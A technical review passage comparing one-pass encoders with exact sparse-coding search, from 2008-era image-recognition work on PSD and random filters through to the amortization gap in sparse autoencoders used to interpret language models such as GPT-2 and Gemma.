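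The theorem does not cover contrast normalization, but removing normalization from the group's two-stage system cut the accuracy of random filters from 62.9% to 33.7%. Selectivity and tolerance to shifts can therefore explain only part of the random filters' performance.

Saxe and colleagues also measured how much training improved accuracy in 11 architectures with different filter and pooling sizes. They learned the filters without labels, using a method related to invariant PSD, and then fine-tuned them. Training improved every architecture. On grey-scale CIFAR-10 images, the best trained network reached 59.5% and the best random one 53.2%. But many trained networks did worse than random networks with better-chosen sizes. The experiment does not separate unsupervised learning from fine-tuning, so the 6.3-point difference between the best networks reflects both.

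### Larger labelled datasets

Random filters do comparatively well on Caltech 101 because it has so few labels. The group repeated the comparison on NORB, a set of photographs of five kinds of object taken from many angles, with up to 4,860 training images per category. With small training sets, fixed random filters did about as well as supervised ones. As the number of labels grew, the error rate kept falling for supervised filters but stayed high for random ones. Fixed PSD filters were significantly better than fixed random ones, but supervised training worked better than either.

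Starting from PSD filters and then fine-tuning helped most with fewer than 100 images per category. With the full training set it made almost no difference, with an error rate of 5.5% from a PSD start and 5.6% from a random one. The results on this dataset fit the group's stated reason for using PSD, which was a shortage of labels.

Rigamonti and colleagues also found that learned filters beat random ones, even with plain convolution, and concluded that sparsity is important for learning the filters. Their system had no contrast normalization, so their result agrees with the second row of the group's table, where PSD filters also performed much better.

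The group's best MNIST result, a 0.53% error rate, came from a network initialized with PSD filters. This was the lowest error rate reported without distorted training digits, but there was no randomly initialized network for comparison.

### Exact and one-pass codes from the same dictionary

Experiments with random filters showed that learning was often unnecessary, but not whether a given dictionary works better with exact codes. *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization* (Coates and Ng, 2011) tested this by combining each of several dictionaries with each of several encoders. One encoder found exact sparse codes. Another computed soft-threshold features in one pass, with a fixed threshold and no training. Both kept positive and negative weights as separate features.

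| Dictionary | CIFAR-10, exact | CIFAR-10, one pass | Caltech 101, exact | Caltech 101, one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 74.0% | 73.2% | 67.2% | 66.6% |
| Randomly chosen inputs | 76.6% | 78.1% | 72.6% | 64.3% |
| Sparse coding | 78.5% | 78.5% | 72.6% | 67.7% |
| Vector quantization | 78.7% | 78.9% | 71.9% | 63.2% |

On CIFAR-10, skipping the search did not reduce accuracy with any of the three dictionaries derived from data. On Caltech 101, it lowered accuracy by 4.9 points with the sparse coding dictionary and by over eight points with the other two. Part of this loss came from the fixed threshold. When Coates and Ng adjusted the threshold for each input so that exactly 20 features were active, the one-pass encoder reached 70.1% with the sparse coding dictionary, recovering about half of the loss.

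They attribute the rest to the small number of labels, since exact codes also did better on CIFAR-10 when labels were few. On STL-10, which also has few labels, exact codes reached 59.0% and one-pass codes 54.9%.

This contradicts the impression from the 2008 experiments, in which PSD's encoder did at least as well as exact codes on Caltech 101. The two systems differ in many ways, however. Coates and Ng applied their encoders to SIFT descriptors instead of pixels, used max pooling, and did not train the one-pass encoder. A trained encoder might have lost less accuracy. An advantage of their comparison is that both encoders certainly used the same dictionary, and the result suggests that searching for a sparse code can be worthwhile for recognition when labels are scarce.

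In the table, a dictionary of randomly chosen inputs did as well as one learned by sparse coding when used for exact coding on Caltech 101. A dictionary of random numbers did worse on both datasets, by about five points with exact codes. Coates and Ng conclude that the atoms only need to cover the space of likely inputs, though they expect learning to matter more for small dictionaries. Their dictionary had 1,600 atoms on CIFAR-10, while PSD's first stage had 64 filters.

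### Adding labels and inhibition

In November 2011 Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu, Gregor and LeCun wrote a follow-up, *What is the Best Feature Learning Procedure in Hierarchical Recognition Architectures?*, which tests a more accurate encoder and two new ways of training. They posted it online in 2016 but never formally published it.

The first new method, discriminative PSD, adds the classifier's error to the sparse coding objective. For an image x with label y, the search minimizes

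C(y, z) + ‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where C is the error of a linear classifier that predicts the label from the code z. FISTA finds a code that reconstructs the image, is sparse and also makes the label easy to predict. The program then updates the dictionary, the classifier and the encoder separately. The objective for the search contains no prediction term, so the encoder cannot influence the codes, as in PSD with α = 0.

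Even an encoder with unlimited capacity could not predict these target codes perfectly, because they depend on the label and the encoder receives only the image. If two nearly identical images have different labels, their target codes differ, and an encoder trained on squared error does best by predicting a code between the two.

The second method, sparse-state supervised training, uses neither the dictionary nor the search. The network starts from random filters and learns from labels alone, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of its features. The group got the best results by applying this penalty after pooling. Since nothing in the network reconstructs the image, there is no exact code for its features to approximate.

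The more accurate encoder uses one inhibition step from learned ISTA with a smooth version of shrinkage. In the convolutional network, a single number controls how strongly one map inhibits another, and the inhibition acts only between units at the same position. The encoder can therefore suppress a competing atom at that position but not a shifted copy of the same atom at a neighboring one.

The table shows the main results, all obtained after supervised training of the whole network. The "simple" encoder is PSD's hyperbolic tangent with gains. The networks for Caltech 101 pool the last feature maps at several scales, and those for CIFAR-10 use max pooling.

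| Encoder | Training before or during supervision | Caltech 101 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | None | 65.4% | 70.0% |
| Simple | PSD | 66.2% | 74.7% |
| Simple | Sparsity penalty | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| Inhibition | PSD | 67.8% | 74.8% |
| Inhibition | Discriminative PSD on patches | 70.6% | 74.4% |
| Inhibition | Discriminative PSD, convolutional first stage | – | 77.6% |

In the two PSD rows, the CIFAR-10 networks also had a convolutionally trained first stage.

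### Little gain from the more accurate encoder

The two PSD rows differ only in the encoder. Inhibition raised accuracy by 1.6 points on Caltech 101, where the error margins were 1.0 for the simple encoder and 0.4 for the one with inhibition. On CIFAR-10 it added 0.1 points, or 10 more correct out of 10,000 test images, and 0.5 points without pre-training. By contrast, similar changes to the encoder had cut prediction error by more than three quarters in Gregor and LeCun's tests.

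This is weaker evidence about accurate codes than it seems, because fine-tuning had changed both encoders' weights before the test to reduce classification errors rather than to predict sparse codes. The group also did not report how well either encoder predicted the codes in these networks.

The two encoders can be compared without fine-tuning only by combining results from the two papers. With average pooling and fixed filters, the inhibition encoder reached 60.4% on Caltech 101 in 2011, while the simple encoder had reached 63.7% in 2009 with the same pooling and numbers of filters. Even random filters had reached 62.9% in 2009, although the inhibition encoder predicts the code more accurately than the simple one. The training procedures may have differed in other ways, so these results do not show that more accurate prediction hurt recognition. But they give no reason to think that the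 1.6-point gain after fine-tuning came from better predictions of the code.

Labels made a larger difference. With the inhibition encoder, average pooling and no fine-tuning, changing from PSD to discriminative PSD raised accuracy on Caltech 101 from 60.4% to 66.0%. Fine-tuning the ordinary PSD network gave 66.4%, so using labels after pre-training helped about as much as using them during it. Using them in both stages gave 68.7%.

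### Was pre-training worth the trouble?

Adding a sparsity penalty unexpectedly raised the simple supervised network's accuracy on Caltech 101 from 65.4% to 69.0%, well above the same network with PSD pre-training and only 1.6 points below the best pre-trained system. Rigamonti and colleagues had found that sparse features did not help recognition, but they limited their conclusion to sparsity that is not tailored to telling classes apart. In the supervised network, the penalty acts together with the labels, so training can keep features useful for classification and suppress others.

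The penalty did not work with every encoder. With inhibition and average pooling, the network reached only 64.3%, which the group attributes to poor convergence from random starting values. The simple encoder was easier to train, which outweighed its less accurate codes.

Jarrett and his co-authors concluded that complex pre-training in several stages was unnecessary unless convolutional learning helped, as it did on CIFAR-10. Discriminative PSD trained on patches reached 74.4% there, slightly more than the 73.1% of the supervised network with the sparsity penalty. Training the first stage convolutionally raised this to 77.6%. The researchers suggest that removing redundancy matters more on CIFAR-10 because the maps inside the network have a lower resolution. Convolutional pre-training without labels reached 74.8%, so the labels also contributed.

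CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so scarce labels cannot easily explain why pre-training helped more there than on Caltech 101. Coates and Ng had reported 81.5% earlier that year, above the 77.6% that the paper calls the best result in the peer-reviewed literature. Their system was simpler, with a single stage that used 6,000 atoms from vector quantization and the untrained soft-threshold encoder.

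### What accuracy cannot tell us about the atoms

A recognition score depends on both the encoder and the classifier, and the classifier can correct for many of the encoder's mistakes. In the two-atom example, the one-pass code was (0.9, 0.7) for an input equal to the first atom, and it is (0.7, 0.9) for an input equal to the second. Both codes wrongly show two active atoms when the input contains only one. But a classifier that subtracts the second weight from the first gets 0.2 for the first input and −0.2 for the second, so it tells them apart perfectly, just as it would with the exact codes (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9).

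If an encoder mixes the weights of a good code in a way that a linear formula can undo, a linear classifier can learn to undo the mixing. It could then make the same decisions as it would from the original code, even if no single unit of the encoder corresponded to an atom.

A code can use the right atoms and still give lower accuracy. With randomly chosen patches as the dictionary, exact codes scored 76.6% on CIFAR-10 and one-pass codes scored 78.1%, even though the exact codes are by definition the best solutions to the sparse coding problem for those patches.

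Reconstructing an image from its features, like measuring recognition accuracy, does not test what any single unit represents. In the 2011 follow-up, the group recorded a network's features for a photograph, then adjusted a random image until it produced the same features. With contrast normalization, the results looked more like the original photographs and recognition accuracy was higher, at 64.1% against 59% without it. The group concluded that normalization preserves more information about the image, but that information can be spread over many units. A classifier can combine those units, but that doesn't help someone who reads a single weight as a sign that a particular pattern is present.

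## The encoder gap in sparse autoencoders for language models

Researchers who study language models read sparse codes one weight at a time. A language model represents each token, a short piece of text, as a long vector of numbers that every layer updates. These vectors, called activations, are hard to interpret because a single entry rarely stands for anything recognizable. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a weighted sum of a few atoms from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each atom stands for one concept, so that a nonzero weight means the concept is present. If the encoder gives a nonzero weight to the wrong atom, it misleads the researcher about which concepts are present.

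### From activations to codes

Such a decomposition makes sense if activations are roughly sums of concept vectors. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from an image network, where adding the activations for a picture of an elephant to those for a picture of a pink ball comes close to the activations for a picture of both. A network can store more concepts than it has dimensions if few of them are present at once. Researchers call this superposition, and it forces the concept vectors to overlap.

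For an activation x, the usual sparse autoencoder computes a code z and a reconstruction x̂:

z = f(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Here b and c are biases, and f sets most entries of the code to zero. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) replaces negative values with zero. JumpReLU also zeroes positive values below a trained threshold and leaves larger ones unchanged, while TopK keeps only the k largest values. For Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, x has 2,304 entries, and researchers have trained dictionaries of 16,384 to 524,288 atoms.

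Training reduces the reconstruction error, with either a sparsity penalty or a limit on the number of active units. This is PSD with an infinite α, which forces the code to equal the encoder's output. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) presents the ReLU version as a single pass of learned ISTA with non-negative weights.

### The gap as a formula

Mencattini and colleagues define the amortization gap of an encoder f for an activation x and a dictionary D as

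Δ(x) = Q(f(x)) − min Q(z), where Q(z) = ‖x − Dz‖² + λR(z)

The minimum is over all codes z, and R is a sparsity penalty such as the sum of absolute values. The gap is never negative, and it is zero only if the encoder returns a code that minimizes the objective. The encoder's overall gap is the average over a dataset. In the two-atom example, where the objective had a factor of ½ on the error, its value was 0.354 for the one-pass code and 0.095 for the exact code, so the gap was 0.259.

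A TopK autoencoder has no λ, so the natural comparison is with the code that gives the lowest reconstruction error using at most k atoms. Finding that code is NP-hard, so researchers use a good approximate search, and its improvement over the encoder's code is a lower bound on the gap.

Both versions take the dictionary as given, so an autoencoder with useless atoms could have a gap of zero. In simulations, the experimenter knows the code that generated each input and can also check how well a method recovers it. A search can minimize Q perfectly and still miss the true code if the dictionary is wrong or the sparsity penalty shrinks the weights.

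### Why one pass cannot recover every code

In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, Charles O'Neill, Alim Gumran and David Klindt prove that a one-pass encoder must fail on some codes that a search could recover. They assume that a dictionary of N atoms produces inputs with M dimensions, where N is larger than M, and that every code with up to K nonzero weights can occur, where K is at least 2. They also assume the usual conditions under which a search can recover a sparse code from fewer measurements than it has entries: K log(N/K) is at most M, and the dictionary roughly preserves the lengths of sparse codes.

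The proof starts with an input that contains only the first atom, with weight s. Unit 1 must output s, so its filter response must be s. Adding the second atom to the input gives a code with two active atoms, which is allowed because K is at least 2, and unit 1 must still output s. Since the filter is linear, its response to the second atom alone must be zero. The same holds for every pair, so each filter must be at right angles to every atom except its own. The responses of all N filters to all N atoms would then form a diagonal matrix of rank N. But the input has only M dimensions, so the rank can be at most M, which is a contradiction.

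O'Neill and his co-authors write the proof for ReLU, but the argument covers any function of a single filter response. If the second atom changed unit 1's response, two inputs with different weights on the first atom could produce the same response, and no function of that response could recover both weights. Their version also allows negative weights and requires the encoder to return only absolute values. A ReLU encoder fails this requirement for a simpler reason, because reversing the sign of an input reverses the sign of every filter response but leaves the absolute values of the weights unchanged. The rank argument matters more because it also applies to the non-negative codes of language-model autoencoders.

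The theorem concerns exact recovery of every allowed code, so it does not contradict earlier results in which one-pass autoencoders recover sparse codes. O'Neill and colleagues discuss such results by Rangamani and colleagues (2018) and Nguyen and colleagues (2019). Those results assume that the codes are random or that training starts near the right dictionary, and they guarantee only approximate recovery or success with high probability.

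A rough calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose that 16,384 atoms point in random directions in 2,304 dimensions, and that 20 random ones are active with weight 1. If the filters equal the atoms, interference from the other active atoms has a standard deviation of about 0.09. The active units respond with about 1 and the rest with about 0, so a threshold of 0.5 finds the right atoms for more than 999 codes in 1,000. The weights are still off by about 9%. Interference would be much stronger if an adversary activated the 20 atoms most similar to some inactive one. That atom's unit would then respond with about 1.4, while the units that should be active would respond with about 1.1.

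Such a combination almost never arises by chance. But related concepts in a language model may well occur together and have similar directions, so the calculation for random atoms is probably too optimistic.

Noise creates a problem even with two atoms. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) considers atoms that are either on or off, with Gaussian noise added to their sum. It proves that if an atom overlaps another without being parallel to it, no function of a single filter response gives the exact probability that the atom is on. This is because the encoder should subtract the second atom's contribution before estimating whether the first is on, but only when the second is on, and a linear filter applies the same rule whether it is on or off. The result covers ReLU and JumpReLU encoders but not TopK, where a unit's output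 depends on all the other responses.

### Three atoms, one at a time

The theorem doesn't apply when only one atom is ever active, and one-pass encoders sometimes succeed in that case. For example, if three atoms in the plane are 120 degrees apart, an encoder can use the atoms as filters. Every wrong atom's filter then gives a negative response, which the ReLU sets to zero, so the encoder recovers each code exactly.

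The result is different for the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), where the third is the sum of the first two rescaled to length one. Suppose each atom can occur at any strength up to A. The third atom's unit has a filter (u, v) and fires when the filter response exceeds a threshold t. To avoid firing on either of the first two atoms at strength A, it must have uA ≤ t and vA ≤ t. Its response to its own atom at strength s is (u + v)s/√2, which is therefore at most √2 ts/A. This exceeds t only if s is greater than A/√2, or about 0.71A, so the unit does not fire on its own atom at lower strengths.

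Even above 0.71A, a ReLU unit outputs the wrong weight. If it is scaled to be correct at full strength, it outputs only about 0.49A when the true strength is 0.85A. JumpReLU can output the right weight once it fires, but it still fires only above 0.71A.

Exact inference has no such limit. For an input of strength s along any atom, the exact code has weight s − λ on that atom and zero on the others whenever s > λ, and λ can be as small as we like. TopK with k = 1 also picks the right atom at every strength. For an input along the third atom, the three units respond with 0.71s, 0.71s and s, so TopK keeps the third however weak the input is. Competition between units removes this particular error without a search.

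### Richer encoders on synthetic data and GPT-2

To measure the loss, O'Neill and colleagues generated inputs from 16 atoms in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time. They compared a one-pass encoder to networks with a hidden layer, sparse coding, and inference-time optimization, which keeps a trained autoencoder's decoder and replaces its encoder with a search. They scored each method by the average correlation between each true weight and its best-matching learned weight.

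When encoders were trained directly on the true codes, a network with 1,024 hidden units scored about 0.1 higher than the one-pass encoder. The hidden-layer networks took more computation, but networks of all widths passed the one-pass encoder's final score at about the same total number of operations. The advantage was slightly larger with 1,000 atoms, 200 dimensions and 20 active atoms.

With the true dictionary fixed, the hidden-layer networks scored nearly 10% higher than the one-pass encoder, and a search starting from the one-pass codes scored highest. When each method had to learn its own dictionary, searching with the autoencoder's finished dictionary gave about the same score as its encoder. Sparse coding, which also searched during training, scored over 10% higher, and its atoms matched the true ones about 10% better. The search thus helped mainly when it was also used to learn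 the dictionary. The test was small, with only 1,024 training inputs.

They then trained three methods on 406 million tokens, using 768-dimensional activations from layer 9 of GPT-2 Small and dictionaries of 16,896 atoms. The sparse coding method was the locally competitive algorithm, in which active units inhibit one another, and it ran for 100 steps per batch. They scored each feature with two copies of GPT-4o. The first wrote an explanation of the feature from the tokens that activated it most, and the second used that explanation to predict which examples would activate the feature.

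| Method | Normalized squared error | Active units per token | Dead units | Median interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass encoder | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| Hidden layer of 8,448 units | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Sparse coding | 0.070 | 18.6 | none | about 0.6 |

The hidden-layer encoder reconstructed the activations better with fewer active units, and its features were much easier to explain. It needs about 149 million multiplications per token, compared with 13 million for the one-pass encoder. If each sparse coding step multiplies by the dictionary and by its transpose, 100 steps need about 2.6 billion multiplications per token.

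Sparse coding had a higher error but also used far fewer units, so the table doesn't show which method reconstructs better at equal sparsity. The count of units for sparse coding leaves out those with weights below 0.00001, because no weights were exactly zero. O'Neill and his co-authors say they had not optimized their version of sparse coding for this scale, and they have no explanation for the hidden-layer encoder's high interpretability. Their scoring also relies on the strongest activations, so it may miss errors when a feature is weakly active.

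### Replacing the encoder after training

A search on a frozen decoder gives the most direct measure of the gap. According to *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026), Google DeepMind's interpretability team first tried this on language-model autoencoders in 2024. Mendoza-Smith's own experiments use orthogonal matching pursuit. At each step, it picks the atom with the largest inner product with the residual, then uses least squares to recalculate the weights of all the atoms picked so far.

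On activations from Pythia-70M, a small open model, the search had 15 to 25% less reconstruction error than the trained encoder. The next table shows how well two larger models performed when reconstructions replaced their activations. Setting the activations to zero makes a model's predictions much worse, and each percentage is the share of that damage the reconstruction avoids. The activations have 2,048 entries, and every code uses 64 atoms.

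| Dictionary | Qwen2.5-3B, encoder | Qwen2.5-3B, search | Llama-3.2-1B, encoder | Llama-3.2-1B, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 atoms, 7 nonzero entries each | 82.8% | 90.1% | 60.8% | 72.6% |
| 16,384 atoms, 30 nonzero entries each | 89.4% | 91.4% | 70.7% | 76.5% |
| 16,384 atoms, 102 nonzero entries each | 91.9% | 93.3% | 75.8% | 79.8% |
| 240 full atoms | 90.6% | 90.9% | 76.7% | 77.2% |
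| 816 full atoms | 94.5% | 95.2% | 87.3% | 88.0% |

The search gained up to 12 percentage points with the large dictionaries and less than one with the small ones. This fits the theorem, because 240 or 816 atoms in 2,048 dimensions are not overcomplete, so each filter can be orthogonal to every other atom. But the large dictionaries also have mostly empty atoms, and they use the same weights for encoding and decoding, which prevents their filters from rotating away from competing atoms. The small ones have separate encoders. The table therefore has no figure for an ordinary sparse autoencoder, which has many full atoms and a separate encoder.

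The search was also much slower, handling about 13,000 tokens per second on one graphics processor, compared with about 1.8 million for the encoder. Mendoza-Smith recommends the encoder for live use and the search for offline analysis.

A search that improves reconstruction does not necessarily find the right atoms. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues simulated activations from known concepts and ran FISTA on the dictionaries that sparse autoencoders had learned. FISTA's codes were hardly closer to the true codes than the encoders' were, because the learned atoms pointed in the wrong directions, which no search can correct. With the true dictionary, FISTA's codes let a classifier detect a concept with about 97% accuracy, even in combinations of concepts that were missing from its training data.

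This agrees with O'Neill and colleagues' finding that a search helped with the true dictionary but not with one an autoencoder had learned. It also means that the gap on a frozen dictionary can understate the harm the encoder does, because the encoder's mistakes may already have made the dictionary worse during training.

More training data didn't help the autoencoders in a simulation with 100 concepts, 10 of them active, in 47 dimensions. It did help when sparse codes were computed with FISTA during training: the correlation with the true concepts rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 by 1,000 samples. But this method also failed on larger problems. Its correlation fell to about 0.3 with 10,000 concepts, so using FISTA during training is evidently not enough to learn a large dictionary well.

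Barin-Pacela and colleagues also compared the methods on eight text-classification tasks with activations from Gemma-2-2B. A linear classifier reached 95.8% accuracy on codes from sparse coding, 94.6% on codes from a TopK autoencoder and 95.6% on the raw activations. Sparse coding beat the autoencoder on all eight tasks. The classifier could combine any number of weights, though, so its accuracy doesn't measure whether individual atoms match concepts.

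### Putting the search into the autoencoder

If the encoder's mistakes make the dictionary worse, a natural remedy is to use a better encoder during training. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes one that unrolls matching pursuit, a simpler relative of the search that Mendoza-Smith used. The encoder picks the atom that best matches the input, subtracts that atom's contribution and repeats the process on the residual.

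Matching pursuit differs from TopK, which picks all its atoms at once. For example, if the atoms are (1, 0, 0), (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 1), an input made of the first atom plus half the third gives filter responses of 1, 0.8 and 0.5. TopK with k = 2 therefore picks the first two atoms and misses the third. Matching pursuit subtracts the first atom, which leaves (0, 0, 0.5), so it correctly picks the third atom next.

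Valérie Costa and colleagues conclude in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) that this encoder recovers hierarchical features that standard autoencoders miss. They acknowledge that the method is greedy, so it may not find the best code, and that it assumes each new feature adds something orthogonal to the features already chosen.

A sequential encoder makes training slow, because each of its steps takes as much computation as a whole pass of an ordinary encoder. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* avoids most of this computation by using activations themselves as atoms instead of learning atoms gradually. It adds an activation to the dictionary whenever matching pursuit cannot reconstruct it well enough from the atoms already there. Building such a dictionary takes 1% of the time needed to train a sparse autoencoder, which made the method practical for a model as large as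 Llama-3.1 405B. Coates and Ng had already found that randomly chosen inputs made good dictionaries for images.

Learned ISTA has also been used in sparse autoencoders. In *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, a 2026 post, David Chanin describes asking Anthropic's model Claude to improve autoencoders on synthetic data with 16,384 known features. Claude found Gregor and LeCun's 2010 paper on the method and added a few of its refinement steps to the encoder. The best system raised the F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false activations, from 0.88 to 0.97, matching a classifier trained on the true activations. Refinement contributed only a few hundredths of the increase, and the rest came from other changes to training.

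With more than three refinement steps, or with a trainable step size, the autoencoder reconstructed its inputs better but tracked the true features less well. In early tests on language models, a step size of 0.3 seemed to break the method, and the effects of smaller step sizes were hard to tell from noise. Chanin suspects that Claude partly tuned the system to one synthetic dataset.

One reader of the post reported an F1 score of 0.989 after adding a single correction step after the encoder. For each active unit, the step subtracts all the other atoms' contributions from the input, takes the inner product of the remainder with the unit's own atom, and switches the unit off if the result is small. This applies, once, nearly the same condition that Ranzato's thesis gives for an exact code. The reader had tested the correction only on the synthetic data.

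Vafaii and colleagues' model, BeFOND, has no encoder. It gives each atom a probability of being on and updates all the probabilities together for ten steps. Atoms that are probably on reduce the evidence for atoms that overlap them. The dictionary update also compensates for atoms that are rarely active, which would otherwise get few corrections and learn slowly.

Dictionaries of 524,288 atoms were trained on activations from Gemma-2-2B and evaluated with two tests. The first measures how accurately a classifier can detect a concept from a single feature. The second, RAVEL, changes one attribute in the activations, such as the country a city belongs to, and scores whether the model's answers change for that attribute alone.

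| Method | Training tokens | Accuracy from one feature | RAVEL score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 50 million | 78.9% | 0.827 |
| Another iterative search, standard dictionary updates | 50 million | 75.1% | 0.685 |
| Matryoshka one-pass autoencoder | 50 million | 77.4% | – |
| BatchTopK one-pass autoencoder | 50 million | – | 0.748 |
| Gemma Scope, one pass | 8 billion | 77.4% | 0.756 |

BeFOND did best on both tests, with far less data than Gemma Scope, though its advantage on Gemma was smaller when the classifier could use five features. The other iterative method did worse than the one-pass autoencoders, so iterative search alone doesn't explain the improvement. Much of it may come from the dictionary updates. The best evidence for the search comes from synthetic data, where removing the interactions between atoms made the dictionaries worse, and this effect grew as the atoms overlapped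 more.

### The argument for a weak encoder

A better search might find features that the language model cannot detect. O'Neill and colleagues attribute this concern to *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), in which Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders to a small language model. Later layers of a model process an activation by multiplying it by matrices and applying simple nonlinear functions, so a single neuron has much the same form as a unit in a one-pass encoder. If detecting an atom takes a long search, a single neuron can't detect it either. The atom might then help reconstruct the activation without the model using it in its computation.

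The three atoms from the earlier example show how this could happen. The input (1, 1) could contain the first two atoms, each with weight 1, or the third atom alone with weight 1.41. Exact inference always chooses the third because its sparsity penalty is lower. If the model had stored two concepts and its later layers used them separately, the exact code would include neither. A better search gets closer to the optimum of the sparse coding objective, even where that objective misrepresents the model.

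Chanin's tests support this concern. In *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* (2025), he trained matching-pursuit autoencoders with about 32,000 atoms on Gemma-2-2B and compared them with one-pass autoencoders of equal sparsity. Matching pursuit always gave better reconstructions, but its features were noticeably worse for detecting concepts, whether the classifier used one feature or 16.

The versions with a search also showed more feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire because a more specific one already represents the same information. For example, a feature for words that begin with L might not fire on "lion" because the atom for "lion" already includes that information. This is a case of explaining away that saves an active atom but misleads a reader into thinking the word doesn't begin with L. Chanin recommends one-pass autoencoders for practical work, partly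 because the versions with a search took about 24 hours to train instead of two. He describes his study as not rigorous.

O'Neill and colleagues consider the restriction to weak encoders too severe. The activations come from many rounds of computation, and a model that can build complicated representations over several layers might also use several layers to decode them. Features could then inhibit each other inside the model, with one step of inhibition per layer.

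How much a simple readout can recover depends on how many concepts are active at once. Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that when 100 of a million concepts are active, a search needs about 920 dimensions to recover them, while a purely linear readout needs about 20,000 to do so with a small error. A typical language model has around 4,000 dimensions, so it could store that many concepts, but its neurons could not recover them all accurately in one linear step. Either the model has fewer concepts active at once, or it recovers them in several steps, or it tolerates errors. The estimates leave out constant factors, and a neuron's threshold removes some of the errors that a purely linear readout would make.

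The GPT-2 experiment is some evidence against the concern, because the hidden-layer encoder's features were easier to explain than those of the one-pass encoder. But a feature can be easy for GPT-4o to describe even if GPT-2 doesn't use it. Mendoza-Smith's results are more direct evidence. Reconstructions from a search preserved more of the models' ability to predict text, so the models use at least some of the information that the encoders lost, though not necessarily in the form of those particular atoms. RAVEL tests individual features by changing them and measuring the effect on the model's answers. BeFOND's high score on RAVEL shows that features learned with a search can affect behaviour in a specific way, but it doesn't show whether the model detects those features as precisely as the search does.

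A more direct test would hold the dictionary fixed and use activations for which an encoder and a search give different results for one atom. Removing that atom's contribution would show which of the two better predicts how the model's later layers respond.

The argument for weak encoders resembles the reason for using predictable codes in PSD. Both trade some reconstruction accuracy or sparsity for a code that a simple function can compute. But a photograph has no later layers that read its patches, so PSD's encoder didn't have to match anything in the data. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues could choose any encoder that was fast and worked well for recognition. The argument for weak encoders depends on a factual claim, which could be false, about how a language model reads its own activations.

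With a fixed dictionary, a more flexible PSD encoder brings the codes closer to the exact ones. But if a sparse autoencoder's weak encoder is valuable because it resembles the language model's own neurons, making it more flexible would remove that benefit.

PSD also used a search during training and only the encoder afterwards, which gave better features than a plain autoencoder when the dictionary was highly overcomplete. The same approach might reduce the damage to a language-model dictionary while keeping the weak encoder, although the search would still slow training.
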